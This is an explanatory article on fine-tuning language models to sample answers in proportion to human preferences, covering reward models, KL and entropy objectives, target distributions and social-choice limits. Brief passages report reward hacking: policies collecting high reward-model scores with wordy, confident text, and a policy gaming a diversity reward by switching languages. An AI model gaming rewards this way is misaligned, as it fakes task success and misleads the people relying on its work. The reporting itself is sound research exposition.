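# Fine-tuning language models to sample in proportion to preference

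## What it means to sample in proportion to preference

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the response. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and asking the same question a hundred times will usually produce a mix of responses. Fine-tuning on human preferences, one of the later stages in building a chat assistant, changes these probabilities. Most developers use it to make the responses that people rate highest more likely. A smaller line of research instead aims for a model that gives each answer about as often as people prefer it.

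The field takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. The policy, $\pi(y|x)$, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning. A reward model is another network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an optimizer then adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

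### A question that splits people 51 to 49

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a prompt with two possible responses, where 51% of human labelers prefer one and 49% the other. Suppose the prompt asks what to drink, and the responses suggest coffee (51%) and tea (49%). What training does with this near-tie depends on how the percentages become rewards.

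Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The probability that a person prefers the first to the second is then

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{\exp r_1}{\exp r_1 + \exp r_2}.$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, since adding the same constant to both leaves the probability unchanged. A 51% preference corresponds to a difference of $\ln(0.51/0.49)$, or about 0.04. (A 90% preference would correspond to about 2.2.)

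If the policy suggests coffee with probability $p$, its expected reward is the reward for tea plus $0.04\,p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The policy that maximizes expected reward therefore always suggests coffee. A proportional policy suggests it about 51% of the time, and its expected reward is only 0.02 lower. Exact maximization gives the same result however small the gap in reward is. Xiao and colleagues show that, without some further term in the objective, the optimal policy puts all its probability on a highest-reward response. The reward model in this example is perfectly accurate, so the 49% disappear because of the objective.

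With more than two responses the corresponding formula comes from the Plackett–Luce model:

$$P(y_i) = \frac{\exp r_i}{\exp r_1 + \exp r_2 + \dots + \exp r_n},$$

where $n$ is the number of possible responses to the prompt and $r_i$ is the reward of response $y_i$. If coffee, tea and water have rewards $\ln 5$, $\ln 3$ and $\ln 2$, people choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The same model also covers full rankings, by treating a ranking as a series of choices from whatever remains. The chance that someone ranks coffee first, tea second and water last is $0.5 \times 0.3/(0.3+0.2)$, or 30%. Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference matching when its response probabilities equal these Plackett–Luce choice probabilities under the reward model.

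The proposal applies only to prompts that have no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or taste. This restriction is sensible because the model would otherwise reproduce labelers' errors. If 2% of labelers picked the wrong capital of France, the model would name the wrong city 2% of the time. The formula also gives the same 51% whether 51% of people always prefer coffee or each person prefers it 51% of the time, and a single reward model does not distinguish these cases.

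### Entropy and the KL penalty

Developers rarely maximize reward alone, for a reason unrelated to minorities. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and Lambert describes policies that learn to collect high scores with wordy, confident text that helps nobody. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

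The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term, and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point.

A model can stay close to the reference model without matching human proportions. The exact solution of this objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, so if the reference model already suggests coffee 99% of the time, that imbalance carries over. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost vanish, preference collapse. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats the problem as most serious on prompts that ask for opinions rather than facts.

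An alternative is to reward spread directly. The entropy of a policy,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \pi(y|x),$$

is zero when one response has all the probability and largest when all responses are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a policy that always suggests coffee has entropy 0, an even split has 0.6931 and the 51/49 split has 0.6929. Adding entropy to the reward, at exactly the right weight, makes the preference-matching policy the optimum. Entropy alone carries no information about who wanted what, though: a policy that reverses a 90/10 preference and gives the minority answer nine times in ten has the same entropy as one that gets it right.

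### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Once there is a target distribution, meaning the distribution over responses that the policy should reproduce, KL divergence can also measure how far the policy is from that target. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ the definition is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero only when they are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result. Forward KL puts the target first and averages over responses drawn from the target, while reverse KL puts the policy first and averages over the policy's responses.

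If the target is 51% coffee and 49% tea but the policy suggests coffee 99% of the time, the forward divergence is $0.51 \ln(0.51/0.99) + 0.49 \ln(0.49/0.01)$, or 1.57. It is high because the policy neglects tea drinkers: the tea term is 1.91, while the coffee term is negative. The reverse divergence is $0.99 \ln(0.99/0.51) + 0.01 \ln(0.01/0.49)$, or 0.62. Tea has little effect on it because the tea term is weighted by how often the policy suggests tea, which is only 1% of the time.

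| Target (coffee/tea) | Policy (coffee/tea) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51/49 | 0 | 0 |
| 51/49 | 99/1 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| 51/49 | 99.9/0.1 | 2.69 | 0.67 |
| 51/49 | 100/0 | infinite | 0.67 |
| 99/1 | 51/49 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 100/0 | 51/49 | 0.67 | infinite |

As the policy's probability of tea falls to zero, forward KL grows without limit while reverse KL levels off at 0.67. Minimizing forward KL therefore pushes the policy to cover every answer. The last two rows show the opposite error, in which the policy often gives an answer that is rare or impossible under the target. Reverse KL is larger than forward KL there, so minimizing it pushes the policy to avoid unlikely answers. Many papers call these two behaviors mass-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability. Mass-covering has a drawback, since forward KL often leaves noticeable probability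 on poor responses, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, notes.

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy matches its target exactly, and a policy that brings either close to zero closely matches it. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the forward KL is at most $\delta$, no response's probability is off by more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. A forward KL of 0.02 thus caps the error at ten percentage points. The paper presents this as an advantage over ordinary reward maximization, but the inequality holds for reverse KL too. The choice of direction matters when training doesn't bring the policy close to its target, as is normally the case.

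The labels can also mislead when KL is a penalty against the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the target depends on the penalty and its weight $\beta$ as well as on the reward. When the penalty is weak, KL in either direction tends to produce a target concentrated on one high-reward region. Switching to forward KL in the standard objective therefore does not guarantee that the 49% are preserved.

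### Proportions, variety and coverage

Complaints that fine-tuned models "lack diversity" run together three aims which need different evidence.

Sampling in proportion to preference can mean matching stated proportions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define a distributionally pluralistic model as one that is as likely to give each response as a particular reference population is. Somebody has to name that population, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this in its test by comparing a model meant to match a country with the response frequencies observed there. Preference matching takes its proportions from a reward model instead of a survey, but these are also specific numbers that the policy can fail to match.

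Sorensen, Moore and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. A proportional model often repeats common opinions, even harmful ones. It is unclear whose distribution a general-purpose chatbot should match, and frequency data may not exist for many open-ended questions. Randomness is also a problem when an operator needs tight control over the model's behavior. These are reasons not to use proportional sampling everywhere, but they are much weaker when the goal is to represent a known population, such as when researchers use a model to pilot a survey.

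Variety is a different aim, and it needs no target. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 22 tasks with many valid answers. For each prompt, it drew 100 responses and recorded the share that were valid, the share of valid responses that were unique, and the number of distinct valid responses (yield). It treated this separately from distributional alignment, in which each output has a target probability. Its exact-match count suited tasks whose answers a program can check, but on the drinks question it would count a hundred differently worded recommendations of coffee as a hundred distinct answers. Any claim about proportions has to count outcomes instead, where an outcome is the answer a response gives, however it is worded.

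Variety in wording is also easy to fake. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a policy for distinct four-word sequences as well as for quality. On mathematics problems, the policy often raised its diversity score by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was, and it became less accurate than a model trained with no diversity reward. Even real variety can fail to match the proportions of people's preferences. If 90% of people prefer one answer and 10% prefer another, a policy that gives each answer half the time is more varied than one that matches the 90/10 split, but it gives the minority answer five times as often as it should.

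The remaining aim is coverage, which means finding at least one correct solution in several attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of doing so in $k$ sampled responses. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $c$, pass@k equals $1-(1-c)^k$. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50% because the model now never solves the second problem.

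Real models show the same pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained versions did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems at the edge of the base model's ability, where training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one. The measure is also imperfect, because when answers are numbers, enough attempts will eventually hit the right one by luck (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2025).

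Much of the recent evidence on training toward distributions concerns coverage. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates forward KL to preserve several lines of reasoning, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trains toward an equal share for every correct answer, a target that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds that few papers try to match a model's output distribution to a distribution of human values. Results on reasoning tasks are still relevant to proportional sampling, because a method that eliminates rare correct solutions will probably eliminate minority answers too. But success on those tasks is weaker evidence that a method samples in proportion to preference. A policy that suggests tea only 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of suggesting it at least once in 100 draws, so it would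 almost always pass a coverage test even though its share of tea is 44 percentage points too low.

### The order of the work

To get the 51/49 split in practice, a developer first has to choose the target by deciding whose preferences count, on which prompts, and whether the numbers come from a reward model, a survey or a rule. Even a perfect optimizer will reproduce a badly chosen target, which is how GX-Chen and colleagues explain much of the collapse seen in ordinary training. The developer then needs a training objective whose optimum is that target, although training uses a finite number of samples and may stop well short of the optimum. After training, the developer has to draw many responses, sort them into outcomes and compare the frequencies with the target, because neither a falling loss nor a higher entropy establishes a match. The developer also has to preserve the quality of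 the text. When Xiao and colleagues first applied their matching objective directly, the trained models failed to produce human-like text, and the researchers had to restrict the matching to responses to which the reference model already assigned a reasonably high probability.

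## Choosing the target distribution

A target distribution must give a probability to every possible response, and there are far too many responses to list. Developers instead write a formula that gives each response $y$ a non-negative score, $P(y)$, and define the target as

$$p(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} P(y').$$

The sum $Z$ is the partition function, and researchers call this kind of target energy-based, a term from physics. The formula makes it easy to compare two responses, since $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. It doesn't give a way to generate responses, so a developer has to train a policy to approximate the target. Choosing a target means choosing $P$, and the literature has five main options.

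### Five formulas

The preference-matching target that Xiao and colleagues proposed is the softmax of the reward (leaving out the prompt $x$, and writing $\propto$ for "proportional to"):

$$p(y) \propto \exp r(y).$$

Ordinary KL-penalized training has a different target, in which the reference model's probability multiplies the exponential:

$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(r(y)/\beta\right).$$

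This follows from rearranging the KL-penalized objective, with $p$ and $Z$ belonging to this second target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}\right] = -\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) + \beta \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = p$. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same as minimizing reverse KL to this target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

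Some requirements have no degrees, such as a ban on curse words. For these, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, filter the reference model with a test $b(y)$ that equals 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails:

$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, b(y).$$

Other requirements concern the output as a whole. A developer may want half of all generated texts to mention a female character, but a single text either mentions one or doesn't. Khalifa and colleagues handle this with a feature $\phi(y)$, equal to 1 for texts that mention a female character and 0 for the rest, and a number $\lambda$ that they adjust until the average of $\phi$ reaches the stated value:

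$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\lambda \phi(y)\right).$$

If the reference model mentions women in 20% of its texts, multiplying the probabilities of those texts by $e^{\lambda} = 4$ and renormalizing gives an even split, because $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, the share of the other texts. The relative probabilities within each group don't change. This target and the filtered one are each the closest distribution to the reference model that meets their respective requirement, as measured by $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) treat the filtered target as expressing a preference through a rule, this one through an average over all outputs, and the KL-penalized target through a score.

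The fifth option uses the reward itself as the score:

$$p(y) \propto R(y), \qquad R(y) \ge 0.$$

This is the usual target for generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects step by step. *FlowRL* (2025) adapts them to language models. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) aims for the same proportions by changing how a standard reinforcement learning algorithm assigns credit.

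### One example, five results

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which people choose 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The reference model produces them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the exponentials of the rewards are proportional to the choice probabilities, so we can use 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in their place. With $\beta = 1$, the KL-penalized scores are $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, $0.09 \times 0.3 = 0.027$ and $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. Dividing each score by their sum gives each answer's probability.

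| Target | Scores | Shares (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of reward | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| Reference model times exponentiated reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.54, 0.027, 0.001 | 95.1 / 4.8 / 0.2 |
| Reference model with the third answer filtered out | 0.9, 0.09, 0 | 90.9 / 9.1 / 0 |
| Reference model adjusted to give the first answer 60% of the time | 0.15, 0.09, 0.01 | 60 / 36 / 4 |
| Raw reward, with rewards of $\ln 6$, $\ln 3$ and 0 | 1.79, 1.10, 0 | 62 / 38 / 0 |

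Only the softmax reproduces the preferences. The fourth target gives the first answer the right probability because the developer specified it, but it divides the remaining 40% as the reference model would. Also requiring the second answer to appear 30% of the time would bring the target to 60/30/10. The developer would need to know those figures beforehand, so this target suits cases where the proportions come from a survey.

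Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't make the KL-penalized target proportional to preference. A larger $\beta$ moves it toward the reference model's 90/9/1 and a smaller one moves it toward 100/0/0, so the first answer never drops below 90%. At $\beta = 1$, the target multiplies the reference model's odds by people's preference odds. These are 10 to 1 and 2 to 1 for the first answer over the second, so the target's odds are 20 to 1. Xiao and colleagues show that this target matches the reward model only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives the answers equal probability, and that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence (a wider family of measures of difference between distributions) doesn't remove the bias.

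Their measurements suggest that reference models usually assign very different probabilities to the two responses in a pair. They drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and calculated one response's share of each pair's total probability. This share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were spread widely between those extremes. They suspect that length is responsible. A response's probability shrinks roughly exponentially as the response gets longer, so two responses of different lengths can have very different probabilities even if people like them equally.

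The reference model is still worth including because it contains most of the information about what counts as fluent text. Reward models learn from comparisons of readable responses, so their scores for gibberish may be meaningless. The softmax target gives some probability to every possible string, and a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $10^{45}$ strings that are ten tokens long. Even if each scored 50 points below a good response, making it about $10^{22}$ times less likely, together they would be far more likely than the good response.

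### Many wordings of one answer

The number of strings affects the target distribution even when all of them are sensible. Suppose the first of the three answers has ten wordings that people like equally well, and the other two answers have one wording each. A softmax over strings counts the first answer's 0.6 ten times, so the totals are 6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first answer's share rises from 60% to about 94%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. To keep the 60/30/10 split, a developer has to define the target over answers and divide each answer's share among its wordings.

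Targets that include the reference model as a factor avoid this problem. If the reference model divides its 90% among ten wordings, each wording contributes 9% and the total doesn't change. So the factor that distorts the proportions in the KL-penalized target also prevents duplicates from adding to the total.

Duplicates can distort the reward model too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda scores, if it has unlimited comparisons and can assign any reward to any response. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random response from the comparison set, so it depends on what else is in the set, including duplicates.

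Suppose 55% of people prefer a response recommending coffee to one recommending tea. If the developer compares only these two responses, the softmax target is 55% coffee and 45% tea. The developer then adds a clumsier recommendation of tea, which everyone ranks just below the original one. Coffee wins 55% of its comparisons with either tea response. The original tea response wins 45% of the time against coffee but always beats the clumsy version, so its average is 72.5% and its reward is now higher than coffee's. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards give softmax shares of about 33% for coffee, 55% for the original tea response and 12% for the clumsy one. Adding a response that nobody ranks first has raised tea's total share from 45% to 67%.

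*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on how the developer samples responses for comparison. The sampling procedure therefore helps determine the target, even if the developer thinks of it as routine data collection. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors. It provably limits the effect of near-duplicates if small changes in a response cause only small changes in people's preferences, but the developer must decide how to measure similarity.

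### Rewards without a fixed zero

Another problem with raw-reward targets is that adding the same constant to every reward changes the target. Two answers with rewards of 2 and 1 get 67% and 33% of the probability. If the developer adds ten to both rewards, making them 12 and 11, the shares become 52% and 48%. The softmax gives 73% and 27% in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the rewards.

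Comparison data determine rewards only up to an added constant, because Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on evaluating reward models, points out that this constant can also vary between prompts. A target proportional to the raw rewards might therefore be nearly even on one prompt and lopsided on another for reasons unrelated to what people prefer. The rewards can also be negative, but Sinha and colleagues' result requires nonnegative rewards with a positive sum.

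Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the softmax or KL-penalized targets. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method (DPO) for training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves for the KL-penalized case that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Fitting the reward model to ratings instead of comparisons fixes the additive constant, because the regression loss penalizes rewards that are too high or too low on average. But the zero of a rating scale is also arbitrary. If two answers are rated 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, the model would sample them 67% and 33% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same judgments would be 1 and 0, and the model would never sample the second answer.

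Raw rewards make more sense when zero has a clear meaning. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), the reward for a sentence is its probability under the original language model, adjusted by a temperature setting to favor more likely sentences. A reward of zero then means the sentence should never appear. Zero would also have a clear meaning if the reward were the fraction of automatic tests a program passes, but a developer would still have to decide whether a program that passes twice as many tests should appear twice as often.

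A developer who has Bradley–Terry rewards can exponentiate them first, so that sampling in proportion to the results gives the softmax. Unlike the raw-reward target, the softmax depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling rewards of 2 and 1 changes the softmax shares from 73/27 to 88/12 but leaves the raw-reward shares at 67/33. Comparison data determine the scale, since the difference between two rewards should equal the log odds that one response is preferred to the other. Reward models may still get the scale wrong, and Xiao and colleagues treated it as a setting to tune, reasoning that a rescaled reward may be closer to the true one.

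### What the proportions stand for

The softmax shares are people's choice probabilities if the Plackett–Luce model is correct, but that model is restrictive because it requires odds to multiply. If 60% of people prefer the first response to the second, and 60% prefer the second to the third, the odds are 1.5 in each case. The odds of preferring the first to the third must then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which means 69% of people prefer the first. Real populations may not behave this way. In the example with the clumsy tea response, 55% of people have coffee as their first choice, but the fitted softmax gives it 33%.

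A weaker requirement is that the reward ranks responses in the order that majorities prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, if no pair is tied, a reward function can do this if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. In a Condorcet cycle, majorities prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and the last to the first. This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three drinks as coffee, tea, water, another third as tea, water, coffee, and the rest as water, coffee, tea. Two-thirds then prefer coffee to tea, two-thirds prefer tea to water, and two-thirds water to coffee. A reward function would have to score coffee above tea, tea above water, and water above coffee, which is impossible.

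The paper also estimates how common cycles are. There are six ways to rank three responses, and when the researchers assigned random shares of the population to these rankings, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. This holds for any fixed number of labelers of three or more, if they draw their rankings independently from a model in which the strengths of any two responses differ by at most a fixed factor.

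The result is only about whether a very large set of responses contains at least one cycle. Most of the majority preferences could still be in a consistent order. Prompts with two possible answers can't have cycles. If the set of answers is fixed and the answers differ in strength, a large enough group of labelers will almost always produce a consistent order under the same random model.

The presence or absence of a Condorcet cycle also doesn't reliably show whether a softmax target will have the right proportions. The example with the clumsy tea response has no cycle, since a majority prefers coffee to both alternatives, but the fitted reward is still highest for tea. The three-way cycle, however, is symmetrical, so the fitted rewards are equal and the softmax gives each drink a third, which is the share of people who rank it first.

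Developers can avoid forcing a cycle into a single ranking by training on pairwise preferences directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the solution is known in social choice theory as a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a maximal lottery spreads probability over the responses in a cycle, but if one response beats every other by majority vote, it puts all the probability on that response, even if the split is 51/49. The method therefore doesn't make a minority's share of the probability depend on the minority's size.

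Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the individual judgments on each pair with the majority's verdict. A 51% majority and a 99% majority then produce the same label, and no choice of target distribution can recover the difference from those labels.

### Estimating group shares from pairwise comparisons

If the aim is to represent groups of people, a more direct target gives each response the share of the population that ranks it first. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to picking a person at random and giving that person's favorite answer. Pairwise percentages don't determine these shares. Suppose half the population ranks coffee first, tea second and water third, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every comparison is a 50/50 tie, and the first-choice shares are 50% coffee, 0% tea and 50% water. If the two rankings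 are instead tea, coffee, water and its reverse, every comparison is still a tie, but tea has 50% and coffee has none.

One solution is to collect more comparisons from each person. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person is not enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, but two are enough under mild structural assumptions.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work with ordinary pairwise data and look for limits on the shares instead. Everyone whose first choice is response $y_i$ will pick it in every comparison. The share of such people, $w_i$, therefore can't be larger than the response's worst result against any alternative:

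$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \text{ over } y_j).$$

Their target makes each response's probability proportional to this upper limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n}.$$

In the example with the clumsy tea response, the limits are 0.55 for coffee, 0.45 for the original tea response and 0 for the clumsy one. They sum to 1, and the target is 55/45/0, matching the true first-choice shares. In the example with opposite rankings, all three limits are 0.5 and the target gives each drink a third, so each group's favorite gets only a third even though each group is half the population.

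Each response is guaranteed at least $1/(u_1 + \dots + u_n)$ of its correct share, so a larger sum of limits allows a larger error. If the limits sum to 1.5, each response gets at least two-thirds of its correct share. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparison data without knowing the true shares. However, Kim and colleagues prove that with $n$ responses, no method based on pairwise preferences can always give every group more than $2/n$ of its correct share, so any guarantee that holds in every case is weak when $n$ is large.

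This target also reduces the benefit of misreporting preferences. A group that makes up a share $w$ of the population can't raise the probability of its favorite response above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting. Under reward maximization or the Nash approach, a group can sometimes raise it to 100%.

Kim and colleagues first tested the target without a language model, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They sampled 100,000 pairwise comparisons, calculated a policy from them, and repeated this 50 times. To measure alignment, they divided the policy's probability of picking each movie by the true share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest ratio. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the policy never picks some group's favorite. They also measured how often people would prefer the policy's choice to a movie picked at random.

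The proportional target scored 0.49 for alignment and won 60% of comparisons with a random choice. Reward maximization and the Nash approach won 78% and 77%, but both scored 0 for alignment. An extra parameter that concentrates the policy on responses with higher limits moved the results smoothly between these extremes. The limits were loose estimates of the true shares, averaging 0.189 when the true average was 0.05. The average limit alone would guarantee an alignment of only about 0.26, well below the 0.49 that the proportional target achieved.

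The results with language models were weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on ten questions about favorite colors with ten possible answers each, using comparisons from 1,000 simulated people. Alignment was 0.09 with the proportional target and 0.00 with DPO. So the model trained with the proportional target still produced at least one color at less than a tenth of its correct rate, even though it beat the original model in only 62% of comparisons, against 86% for the DPO model.

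They also trained on Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset of 52,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. Alignment rose from 0.38 with DPO to 0.50 with the proportional policy for style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for expertise. The proportional policy's win rate was about one percentage point lower than DPO's in each case. GPT-4.1 also classified the responses, which added noise to the alignment scores.

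The language-model experiments used simulated people, and the alignment measure counts only first choices. Someone whose favorite answer is rare but whose second choice is common is classed as badly served, though they may be fairly happy with the output. Training takes about as much compute as standard reward-based training and more than DPO, because the developer has to learn the limits $u_i$ before training the policy.

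## Training with a preference-matching entropy term

To train a model toward the softmax of the reward, a developer needs an objective whose best solution is that softmax. Xiao and colleagues derived one by adding an unknown function of each response's probability to ordinary reward maximization, then solving for the function that makes the softmax optimal. The function is minus the logarithm of the probability, and its average over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania.

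### Deriving the entropy term

Take one prompt with $k$ possible responses, and write $r_i$ for the reward of response $y_i$ and $\pi_i$ for its probability under the policy. With $R$ as the unknown function, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k} \; \sum_{i=1}^k \pi_i\left(r_i + R(\pi_i)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^k \pi_i = 1.$$

This formulation treats the probabilities as numbers that the developer can set freely. It assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Neither assumption is exactly true of a real model.

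A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ takes care of the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^k \pi_i\left(r_i + R(\pi_i)\right) + \lambda\left(\sum_{i=1}^k \pi_i - 1\right).$$

At the optimum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to each $\pi_i$ is zero:

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \lambda = 0.$$

The solution is supposed to be the softmax, $\pi_i = \exp(r_i)/Z$. In that case $r_i = \log \pi_i + \log Z$, and substituting this for the reward gives

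$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + c,$$

where $c$ collects everything that is the same for all responses. Differentiating removes $c$ and leaves a differential equation for $R$ alone:

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0.$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating $-1/\pi$ twice and dividing by $\pi$ therefore solves the equation:

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

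The two constants have no effect on which policy is best. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's score. The last term contributes $\pi_i \times C_2/\pi_i = C_2$ for each response, which comes to $kC_2$ whatever the policy does. (Xiao and colleagues use $C_1$ to subtract the average reward, which makes training more stable.) What remains is reward plus entropy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y|x)\right].$$

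So far the argument shows only that no other function could work. To show that this one does, write $p$ for the softmax target and replace $r(x,y)$ with $\log p(y|x) + \log Z$, as in the earlier rearrangement of the KL-penalized objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \log \pi\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log p - \log \pi\right] + \log Z = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) + \log Z.$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximizing reward plus entropy is the same as minimizing reverse KL to the softmax. In the coffee and tea example, if the reward is 0 for tea and 0.04 for coffee, a policy that always suggests coffee scores 0.04. The 51/49 policy scores about 0.71, with 0.02 from reward and 0.69 from entropy. The gap of 0.67 is the reverse KL divergence of the coffee-only policy from the target.

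Xiao and colleagues also let the added function vary with the response. The constant $C_2$ may then differ between responses, but $C_1$ may not. The ordinary KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ breaks the rule for $C_1$ because it also adds $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which usually differs between responses. They also note that stopping standard training early can limit the damage, but the objective's target is still biased.

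Another extension in the paper covers preference models that replace the exponential with another increasing function $g$, so that people choose responses in proportion to $g(r)$. This extension is less secure, because the proof needs each reward to equal $g^{-1}(\pi_i)$ plus a constant shared by all the responses, which holds only if $g$ is an exponential. Suppose $g(r) = r$ and two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, so that people choose them 67% and 33% of the time. The paper's formula then gives $R(\pi) = -\pi/2$, apart from terms that don't affect the best policy, and the best policy under that objective gives the first response 100% of the time.

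### Why the weight must be 1

Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning, where developers tune the weight to get the best performance. For preference matching, the weight on the entropy has to be exactly 1. With a weight of $\tau$ the objective is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \tau H(\pi)$, and dividing it by $\tau$ doesn't change which policy is best. The result is the matching objective with rewards of $r/\tau$, so its optimum is

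$$p(y) \propto \exp\left(r(y)/\tau\right).$$

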